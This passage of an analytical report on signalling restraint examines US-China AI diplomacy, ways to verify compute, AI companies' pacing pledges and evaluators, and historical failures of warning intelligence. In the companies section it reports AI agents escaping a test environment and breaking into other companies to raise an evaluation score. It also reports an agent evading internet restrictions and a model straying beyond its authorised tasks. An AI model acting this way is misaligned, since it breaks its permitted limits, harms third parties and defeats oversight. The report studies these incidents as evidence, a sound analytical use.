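Attending the talks is weak evidence that either country will show restraint, because even a government developing AI as fast as it could would want to learn about its rival. Former American officials quoted by Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, valued the talks for what Washington could learn about Beijing's advances and weaknesses, and Beijing presumably hopes to learn about Washington's.

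The alert channel might produce better evidence. A government would seldom invent a report that it had lost control of its own AI system, because the admission is embarrassing and may reveal secrets. Silence would be much less informative, because a government can hide an accident, as the Soviet Union did after the anthrax leak of 1979. The two sides would also need to agree on what counts as an incident. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) describes an unofficial dialogue in November 2025 in which experts worked through specific scenarios, partly to clarify what each side meant by "loss of control".

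Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had also agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement, and Xi's published remarks were only about keeping AI under human control in general. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes that neither government has explained what counts as a major action or how anyone would monitor compliance.

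The understanding is plausible in peacetime, because neither president wants to lose control of his own army, but war would change the incentives. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. He fears that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A human would technically still be in charge even if an officer approved every recommendation within seconds.

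### Chips, contracts and partners

Advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, and the best designs come from American companies, mainly Nvidia. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since 2022. In the months before the May 2026 summit, Washington eased controls on some chips, including Nvidia's H200, and Beijing suspended its controls on rare earths until November, according to a contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.

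In late 2026 the two governments took friendly and hostile steps within days of each other. The details below come from HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* for the new American chip rule, VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) for the mineral exports, and The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* for the final disputes.

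| Date | Step towards cooperation | Step towards competition |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November | | Washington acts to stop Chinese firms using advanced American chips in data centres abroad |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi agree to write an action plan for "strategic stability" | The chip rule takes effect, with licences needed for shipments to five countries |
| 24 November | China extends its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | The extension lasts two months, and sales for American military use stay banned |
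| 25 November | | Washington announces plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods |
| 30 November | | China restricts exports of some advanced robots, and Washington warns companies about doing business in China |

Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. This assurance was personal, like Grey's to Bethmann, and would lapse when Trump or Xi left office. Trump had about two years left, and officials in his administration were already pressing for tighter controls.

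Each government describes its own restrictions as protection. In Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* (2026), a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson calls China's new laws "defensive in nature" and suggests that those who feel nervous about them are the ones who abuse sanctions. Senator Connally and Dean Acheson defended NATO almost the same way in 1949. At the same time, the ministry treats American chip controls as an attempt to suppress China's AI industry, while Washington justifies them on national security grounds.

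Both armed forces are also buying AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Researchers at CSET, a centre for technology policy at Georgetown University, examined more than 2,800 AI-related contract award notices from the Chinese military, dated 2023 and 2024, and found that many winners were not traditional arms suppliers. In both countries, therefore, an outsider can't separate military AI from the civilian industry just by looking at who does the work.

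Both governments are recruiting partners. In December 2025 Washington launched Pax Silica, a group including Japan and South Korea that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. A year later American and European officials resumed talks on China after a gap of more than two years, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk. Beijing offers developing countries help with AI and a larger say in its rules. None of these groupings obliges a member to fight. But chip controls work only if other suppliers join in, so partnerships matter more in this race than in a purely military one.

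### Is China racing towards general AI?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop general AI first. General AI here means a system that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. Critics replied that the commission had shown little evidence of a similar Chinese project. If China isn't racing, an American crash programme might prompt it to start, much as fear of a German bomb drove the Allies to build one.

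The main evidence against the view that China is racing to build general AI is its policy and spending. In August 2025 the Chinese government set targets for spreading AI through industry and daily life, including more than 90% use of AI applications by 2030, but none for general AI. Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. Amazon invested more than twice that in 2025, although not all of it went to AI. Bessent, quoted by Mint, also noted a "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that China could legally buy.

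People who believe China is racing can cite its companies' statements. The founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, has named general AI as its goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has spoken of going beyond it to superintelligence. Alibaba is training its next flagship model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's, according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). William Hannas and colleagues at CSET argued in 2025 that Beijing's emphasis on practical uses may be a route to general AI, because systems deployed throughout a city such as Wuhan could learn from the city.

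The missing H200 orders are weaker evidence than they look. A government that didn't care about general AI would have little reason to buy the chips, but one planning a long race might also refuse them, to secure customers for Chinese chip factories. Slower progress is equally ambiguous, because outsiders may struggle to tell a laboratory that lacks chips from one that has chosen restraint. Anews reports that the new American rules have held back some Chinese models.

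There is good evidence that some Chinese companies are trying to build general AI and that their government wants them to have the means to do so. There is much less evidence that the government has organised a crash programme to build it first. This could change quickly, since Beijing could start such a programme with the existing companies, chips and engineers.

### Four kinds of costly signal

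CSET's 2023 study *Decoding Intentions* gives examples of four mechanisms, applied to AI, that either government could use to show that it meant to hold back. Two of the mechanisms are the tied hands and sunk costs that Fearon described.

A government could commit itself publicly on AI through a policy statement, a vote in an international body or a promise to test models. But Xi doesn't face voters who could remove him for breaking a commitment, and Americans may elect a president who opposes the one their government made. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

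A government can back its assurances about AI with sunk costs, by building testing centres or requiring companies to register their algorithms. But the money is spent whether or not the government keeps its word, and a testing centre also helps a country build better models. China already makes companies register many algorithms, partly to control what its citizens read, so Washington can infer little from the requirement about Chinese restraint abroad.

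Installment costs are those a state keeps incurring over time. CSET's examples are continuing verification of AI systems and accounting for the chips in data centres. They suit a long rivalry because continued compliance renews the assurance and a lapse serves as a warning. China's suspension of its mineral ban works somewhat like this, but with a period of only two months, it gives only brief reassurance. The approach is weaker for AI because the most useful measures require inspections that neither country has accepted and that could expose military or commercial secrets.

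Reducible costs are high at first, but the sender can recover some of them later. For example, a country might pay for models whose reasoning people can examine, which might then be easier to sell. Governments and companies are more willing to bear costs they expect to recover, but a racing state might well bear them for the same reason. An expense that also helps a hostile sender win is a poor assurance by Kydd's test.

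The study adds that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that governments may misread signals not meant for them. For example, an American company might publish a safety method to attract customers, and a Chinese official might mistake it for state policy.

### What outsiders can count

| Evidence | How outsiders can observe it | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Construction of data centres | Satellite pictures, planning documents | Who uses the building, and for what |
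| Power use | Grid connections, generators, cooling equipment | Whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers |
| Chip purchases | Customs records, company accounts | Smuggling, rented computing abroad, home production |
| Algorithms | Published papers and released models | Methods that a laboratory keeps to itself |
| Internal use of AI | Employees and leaked documents | Almost everything else |

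Buildings and electricity give a rough measure of an AI programme's size. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts could run about 70,000 chips like Nvidia's H100, each of which needs about 1.4 kilowatts once cooling and other equipment are included. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the centre could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ in 90 days. That is twenty times the amount of training computation at which European law presumes that a model may pose a systemic risk.

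A smaller project would be much easier to hide. Reaching the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 90 days would take about 3,200 such chips and 4.5 megawatts of power, about what a large factory might use. Better algorithms make hiding easier still. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, two years later, 400 chips could train an equally capable model. Counting data centres might therefore reveal a race to build the most powerful system but miss a secret effort to reproduce one from the year before.

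Chip purchases are becoming a less reliable measure. Anews reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing its chips. Chinese firms have also rented computing in other countries, which does not appear in China's import figures. As these firms turn to chips made in China, customs records will cover even less of the computing they use.

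Outsiders learn about algorithms mainly when laboratories publish. Chinese companies have released many of their models for anyone to download, which gives foreign researchers a good look at what the companies could do at the time of release. If the companies suddenly stopped releasing models, that would be worth noticing, as Flerov noticed in 1942 that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. But the companies might have commercial reasons for stopping.

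### Proposals for verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, sets out six partly independent ways to check that parties are keeping an agreement. Chips could keep secure records of their work. Separate devices could monitor the data passing between chips, and others could monitor physical signs such as power use. Inspectors could interview staff, protected whistleblowers could report violations, and intelligence agencies could look for hidden sites. A party that cheated would have to defeat several of these methods at once. But the researchers stress that much of the technology has not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

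Their proposal is meant for rules on projects that use thousands of advanced chips. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, published a far stricter draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. The low chip limit makes sense if the aim is to catch small projects, since 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations at the rate used above. But inspectors would have to find an enormous number of chips that companies have already sold. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, which would be even harder to police.

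Relying on records kept by the chips themselves would require each country to trust the other's hardware. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a hidden way to track or disable it, which Nvidia denied. Washington would surely be as suspicious of monitoring features designed by Huawei. American export controls have also encouraged Chinese firms to use Chinese chips, so a scheme built around Nvidia's products would cover a shrinking share of Chinese AI work. Separate monitoring devices that both sides had designed and inspected could avoid some of these problems, if engineers can make them hard to tamper with.

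The official proposals of 2026 are much less ambitious. The proposed exchange of test methods and alert channel might prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but they would not show whether either country was secretly training a more powerful model. An agreement to declare the largest data centres would be a modest next step. Each government could check the other's list against satellite pictures, and an undeclared site would be good evidence of cheating. However, even a complete list would not show what the engineers at those sites had discovered.

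## AI companies' promises of restraint

In 2026 the leaders of several AI companies said that the industry should slow down, while their companies went on buying computing power and releasing stronger models. Their main fear was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, until people can no longer follow or control the process. Governments and rival companies had to judge whether these leaders meant what they said, since a company that wanted only its rivals to slow down would also have reason to call for restraint.

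Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. In the strict version, each company does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would prefer a general slowdown to a general race. Assurances would then be useless, because a company would keep racing even if it knew its rivals had stopped. Assurances can help only if some companies would rather slow down together than win alone, like the peaceful states in Kydd's model.

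### From the July letter to the White House accord

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to improve their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. A week later, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case it became necessary.

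The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they disagreed about whether slowing down would be wise. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred planning to panicking. In a statement quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI said that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". OpenAI did not say how anyone would recognise that point, so nothing it did later could contradict the statement.

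Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was more specific on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that their governments then seek an understanding with rivals such as China. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, promising evaluators "employee-like access" to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, replied the same day that "we will do the same" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" but made no commitment.

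On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Trump called morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor and put a board committee in charge. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method. A company could therefore choose an undemanding auditor and still comply. The accord also has no provision on how fast companies develop AI.

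### What the companies were building

International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* lists what the same companies did in the weeks after Amodei's essay. Anthropic released one model on 28 September and another on 7 October, the day OpenAI began rolling out a new version of ChatGPT. Thezvi's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI had also released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by late November, and describes the reaction to Google's new Gemini Neon as very positive.

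These releases did not break Amodei's promise, since he had written that pacing would not mean halting training or technical progress. Anthropic's October model was small and cheap, and probably did little to advance the frontier. But the releases show how much a company could do while still favouring restraint.

The companies were also raising money. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Anthropic had confidentially filed draft paperwork for a share sale and xAI had raised $20 billion. Altman suggested that OpenAI might delay its own share sale to concentrate on safety, but in late September Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Tom's Hardware put the 2026 capital spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion, 77% more than the year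 before.

Much of that money buys computing power, which is poor evidence of a plan to race, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Suppose a company uses 30% of its chips for training and then doubles the total. Training gets no more than before if all the new chips serve customers, but more than four times as much if they all go into training. An outsider couldn't tell which had happened by looking at the data centre. Long contracts are ambiguous too, because a company with a large one has to keep selling to pay for it, even if its chief executive now wants to slow down. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft in November 2025, well before Amodei called for a slowdown.

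Even a trustworthy record of how much computing went into training would not show whether a company was using AI systems to do research. AI systems use chips in much the same way when they do research as when they answer customers. To tell the difference, an inspector would need to know who was giving the instructions and what the work was for.

In November OpenAI published figures for how the perplexity of its models had improved over time, and proposed that other companies do the same to help pace development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. Publishing it would show how well models perform rather than how many chips a company has, but OpenAI's figures cover only the first stage of training. A company could keep its results at that stage steady and still make its models much more capable in the later ones.

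### Letting the evaluators in

Amodei called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace, because so much of the work is invisible from outside. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Six Independent Evaluators Move into Anthropic) reports that the company admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank, for example, can't choose its examiner.

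The negotiations were harder than the September promises implied. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight*. The companies feared for their trade secrets. That fear is reasonable, but a company hiding something embarrassing would cite it too. Anthropic said the Reuters article did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

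On 15 October Anthropic announced terms close to what Amodei had promised. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can redact narrow categories of information. METR may object publicly to the redactions if it thinks they go too far.

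Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. Those on its lowest tier of access need the company's approval to publish. Its first embedded evaluator was to be Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic pays directly and already runs a joint business with, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A favourable report from Accenture would be much weaker evidence than one from METR, because Accenture has more to lose by annoying Anthropic.

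OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, and thezvi describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo Research are spending four months inside the company studying whether models might secretly work against their developers. METR is examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's safety tests but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

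These are serious projects, but they fall short of what Altman promised. The evaluators can't read the company's internal messages and may speak only to certain staff, and none of the four projects is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord commits it to much less than that pledge, so OpenAI may be keeping one promise while quietly dropping the other, or it may be treating the pilots as a first step.

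That autumn OpenAI had also dismissed three safety researchers. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If they are, outsiders have less reason than before to be reassured by a lack of complaints from inside OpenAI, whichever account of the dismissals is right.

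Limited access meant the public had to take OpenAI's word that it had fixed a flaw in the safeguards on GPT-5.5. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested those safeguards, its experts found a way around them in six hours. OpenAI said it fixed the problem before release, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final version.

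Even with full access, evaluators could not prove that a model is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves outside the test. Evaluators are better able to judge whether a company keeps its promises, which is what a rival most needs to know.

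### Fourteen days

On 30 November Amodei promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. He recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

If each new model sped up Anthropic's research by 20% compared with the one before (an invented figure), Anthropic would lose a little over two days of progress by going without the new model for 14 days. It would lose 10 to 15 days by waiting 60 to 90 days. Even if the new model doubled the speed of research, the 14-day wait would set Anthropic back only a week.

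A company determined to win the race could easily accept such a wait, so it fails Kydd's condition for a reassuring concession. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer hopelessly inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Anthropic's models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability, in which case the waits would total 84 days. Amodei described the measure as a small first step that Anthropic might extend, and said it would at least stop a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

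The promise is at least precise enough that METR's staff should be able to see whether Anthropic uses a new model too early. The table compares it with the other promises, including a set that OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it became a more conventional company. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions. It thinks the most important is the directors' duty to consider only OpenAI's public mission when they decide matters of safety and security.

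| Promise | What breaking it would cost | Who could tell |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" (July) | Nothing, since the signatories did not promise to slow down | Nobody |
| Anthropic's access for evaluators (September) | Public criticism from METR, and perhaps resignations | METR and Anthropic's staff |
| OpenAI's matching pledge (September) | Criticism, some of which it has already had | The evaluators and former staff |
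| White House accord (September) | Trouble with the White House, if it chose to object | Hard for anyone, without common tests |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait (November) | Criticism, and possibly a lawsuit from shareholders | METR and Anthropic's staff |
| OpenAI's concessions to the attorneys general | Legal action by a state | The attorneys general, if they can find out how directors reached a decision |

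The promise with the clearest legal penalty concerns what directors think about, which is hard to prove, while the easiest promise to check requires a company to give up only a few days. A promise would be most convincing if breaking it would hurt the company and be easy to detect, but none of these promises would meet both conditions.

### Pauses and their other explanations

Both companies also took steps that delayed their work or lost them sales. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI described pausing some reinforcement learning for two weeks and holding back its largest planned run until 28 August. In late September it paused most work with its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October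 release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks during tests. Anthropic, whose own models had broken into outside organisations during tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

A company that cared only about profit might have done all of this. Breaking into other people's computers is a crime, and a company that learned what its agents had done and changed nothing would be much harder to defend in court. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer and competition law, was already investigating the industry. Customers would also hesitate to buy an agent that ignores its instructions. Shelving the model delayed OpenAI only briefly, since the company had released Astra 6.2 by late November.

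Suppose, again with invented numbers, that after such a breach 95% of companies that really wanted to slow down would pause, and so would 80% of those that did not. A pause would then be only about 1.2 times as likely from a company that wanted to slow down, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. Without a breach, the figures might be 30% and 5%, which would make a pause six times as likely from a company that wanted to slow down.

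Anthropic's latest delay may be closer to this second case. It postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said that no actual or suspected incident prompted the training delay, and METR's staff are well placed to contradict him if that's untrue. But Anthropic had other reasons to delay. It used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems, and it had just sold shares to the public, so another breach would have been particularly expensive. Its share price was up about 8% early on the day of the announcement. Other news may have moved the price, but investors don't seem to have expected the delay to cost them much.

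### Earlier promises

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to stop developing more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. It rewrote the policy that month, and Semafor reported that under the new version Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful company stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

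The argument is sensible, but when rivals all make promises of this kind, the conditions can leave every company free to continue. Suppose two companies each promise to pause when their safeguards are inadequate, provided that they are at least six months ahead. If one leads by three months, neither has to pause. The promises therefore have no effect in a close race, where the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Each company also judges for itself how far ahead it is.

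Anthropic's old promise may never have been very believable, because keeping it could have ruined the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. A rival would find this even harder to check than a promise about Anthropic's lead, because it depends on what Anthropic believes.

OpenAI's best-known broken promise was its July 2023 pledge to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received it and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more. The team's leaders resigned that month and OpenAI disbanded it. Outsiders could not see how the company allocated its computing power, so they learned of the failure only when insiders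 talked.

Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises made to the Biden administration. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting models from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers counted only what companies had disclosed, so a company that kept a promise in secret got no credit, and companies have good reason to be secretive about security. The low scores therefore show that outsiders often couldn't tell whether the companies had kept their word, but don't prove that the companies broke it.

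### How companies differ from states

A company's intentions are in some ways easier to judge than a state's. Engineers who move between laboratories bring knowledge of how their last one behaved. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. A laboratory that breaks a promise may therefore lose staff to its rivals, whereas a general can't easily resign and join the enemy. The companies also share investors and suppliers. Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and nearly all the companies buy chips from Nvidia.

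Courts and regulators can force a company to open its records, which nobody can do to a great power. Now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, investors could sue if it misled them about something that affected their price. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees with Amodei that new safety laws should leave companies liable for harm they cause by carelessness.

Companies also have no armies, so a laboratory that wrongly trusts a rival may lose its market but will not be invaded, which should make trust easier. But a laboratory deciding whether to match a slowdown counts its own lost sales, while most of the harm from an accident would fall on other people. It may therefore keep racing even when the public would think its suspicion of the rival too weak to justify the danger.

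Companies that agree with each other to limit their products may be breaking competition law, a risk that governments don't face when they sign a treaty to limit their weapons. Critics called September's informal agreement a cartel, and Amodei accepts that some useful kinds of coordination would need the government's help.

Trump has refused to support a slowdown, and Anthropic cannot promise restraint on behalf of the United States. Amodei also wants to keep American controls on chip sales to China while the two countries cooperate on safety. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI. Even if Beijing believed everything Amodei said about his own company, it would still have to judge what OpenAI and the American government would do.

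## What the cases show about indicators and those who read them

The table compares the earlier cases. It leaves out Russia's current promises to Europe, the dispute over Taiwan, and the AI companies, because nobody can yet tell how those will turn out.

| Reader and sender | Assurance | Build-up | Allies or partners | Reader's judgement | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain on Germany, 1909 | Fewer than 13 dreadnoughts until the end of 1912 | Battle fleet | Austria-Hungary, Italy | 17 ships likely by spring 1912 | 9 that spring, 13 in December | Doubted a true assurance |
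| Germany on Britain, 1914 | No secret obligation to fight | Larger navy | France, Russia | A hostile ring was closing | Naval talks with Russia, but no agreement | Doubted a largely true assurance |
| Britain on Germany, 1938 | No more territorial claims | Army, air force | Italy, Japan | Chamberlain thought Hitler's aims limited | Occupation of Prague, invasion of Poland | Believed a false assurance |
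| Allies on the German bomb, 1939–44 | None | Reactor research | None in this work | Germany might be ahead | No large programme | Overestimated the danger |
| Soviet Union on Germany, 1941 | Non-aggression pact | 124 divisions in the east | Romania, Finland and others | Hitler would make demands first | Invasion without an ultimatum | Believed a false explanation |
| The West on Soviet biology, 1972–92 | Signed a ban | 40 to 50 secret sites | None in this work | Divided | Moscow admitted cheating | Underestimated the programme |
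| Israel on Egypt and Syria, 1973 | Only an exercise | Armies on two fronts | Each other | War unlikely | Joint attack | Believed a false explanation |
| Soviet Union on NATO, 1983 | No plan to attack | New missiles | The rest of NATO | Air units on alert, leaders probably calmer | No attack | Partly doubted a true assurance |
| United States on the Soviet Union, 1985–89 | Peace and arms cuts | Continuing weapons production | Warsaw Pact | Reagan convinced by 1988, his agencies later | Withdrawal from Eastern Europe began | Agencies doubted a true assurance |
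| The West on Russia, 2022 | No plan to invade | Up to 190,000 troops | Belarus, China | Washington and London expected war, Paris and Berlin did not | Invasion | Paris and Berlin missed the attack |
| Israel on Hamas, 2023 | Apparent wish for calm | Rehearsals, means to breach the fence | Islamic Jihad | Israel had deterred Hamas | Attack | Believed a false impression |

Every sender in the table was arming, and most had allies. This was true of Britain before 1914 and NATO in 1983 as well as Hitler's Germany, so a reader who judged by those two columns alone would have expected an attack nearly every time.

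The last column contains about as many needless fears as missed dangers, but the cases are not a random sample, so it doesn't show which error is more common. The column also simplifies, because some of these judgements were partly successes and partly failures. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) challenges the habit of treating every warning as one or the other. Washington foresaw the invasion of 2022 but misjudged how it would go. Stalin expected a war with Germany eventually and moved armies west, but he didn't believe it would start in June 1941.

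### Working backwards from an attack

Warning analysts usually start from the attack they fear and work backwards. In *Anticipating Surprise*, Grabo (2002) advises them to list, well before any crisis, what a particular enemy would have to do before it could attack. The list should draw on logic, that country's military doctrine and its behaviour in earlier crises. Grabo worked from 1950 to 1975 for the US government's Watch Committee, which looked for signs of attack, and had seen warnings fail over Korea, Hungary, Cuba and Czechoslovakia. *Combating Surprise*, a 2022 CIA article, proposes a similar technique that concentrates on behaviour and the steps that must come before an event.

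The KGB's 292 indicators showed that a list of indicators is of little use unless the analyst also knows how often each one appears in peacetime.

Grabo also warned against settling such questions by majority vote, because the few people who have studied all the details may see something the rest have missed. The Israeli lieutenant who warned of war in 1973 and the intelligence officer known as V. in 2023 both fit her description. But junior officers must also have raised many false alarms, which historians rarely look for.

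The next table ranks five kinds of indicator by how well they separated attackers from other senders.

| Indicator, most useful first | Where it helped, or could have | Where it misled | Usual notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparations that make sense only if war is close | German ships leaving Riga half-loaded, 1941; secret Russian funding, 2021 | Soviet crews arming aircraft, 1983 | Hours to months |
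| Acts that contradict the stated aim | Prague, 1939; Russian reinforcements after an announced withdrawal, 2022 | Grey's evasive denial of naval talks, 1914 | Sometimes none |
| Concessions a hostile party could not afford | Soviet inspections and troop cuts, 1987–89 | Naval agreement of 1935 and Hamas's restraint, both cheap | Months or years |
| Explanations for troop movements | Russia's exercise in Belarus, once it overran its end date | German feint, 1941; Egyptian exercise, 1973 | Weeks |
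| General rearmament and alliances | Germany in the 1930s | Britain before 1914; NATO in 1983 | Years |

Preparations for an imminent war come first among the indicators because a bluffing government has little reason to make them in secret, and an army on exercise has little use for them. But they show only that a government expects war, which it may not intend to start. Soviet crews armed their aircraft in 1983 because their commanders were worried about NATO. A rival government can still use such evidence because it knows whether it plans to attack. Stalin did not intend to attack Germany in June 1941, so he could have asked why German captains were in such a hurry to leave. He should still have considered that Germany might be afraid of him, though little else in its behaviour suggested fear.

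An act can contradict a sender's aim only if the sender or the reader has said clearly what that aim rules out. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) quotes cabinet papers from March 1938 in which Chamberlain said that seizing the whole of Czechoslovakia could not fit Hitler's policy of uniting Germans without taking in other nationalities. This theory was precise enough for Hitler's seizure of the country a year later to refute it, and within days Chamberlain told the cabinet that he could no longer rely on any Nazi assurance.

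Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin, chose a worse test. In July 1937 he wrote that he was disinclined to believe in German aggression against Britain unless Germany broke the 1935 naval agreement. Hitler had little to gain from breaking it early, so he kept it until April 1939, after taking Austria and the Czech lands. Anyone judging a rival's assurances should choose a test that a hostile government would fail early.

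A contradiction also shows only that a sender is dishonest about one subject, as Gorbachev was about biological weapons, and that may not be the subject that matters.

Concessions are the best evidence of peaceful aims, but they rank third because few rivals make one large enough to be convincing. An explanation for troop movements is worth little until someone identifies what it rules out. If the troops are on an exercise, for example, it should end on its announced date, whereas the story that Hitler wanted concessions from Stalin ruled out almost nothing Germany might do.

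The most useful indicators also tend to arrive last. Marwan's message reached Israel less than a day before the attack, too late to call up the reserves properly. Unless its army can fight at once, a country can't wait for evidence that good and has to act on weaker signs, preferably with cheap measures that don't look threatening, such as cancelling leave.

### Counting arms races and alliances

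In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) examined 99 disputes between states. He multiplied the two sides' rates of military growth, so a high score should mean that both had been arming quickly. War followed in 23 of the 28 disputes preceded by such an arms race, and in only 3 of the other 71.

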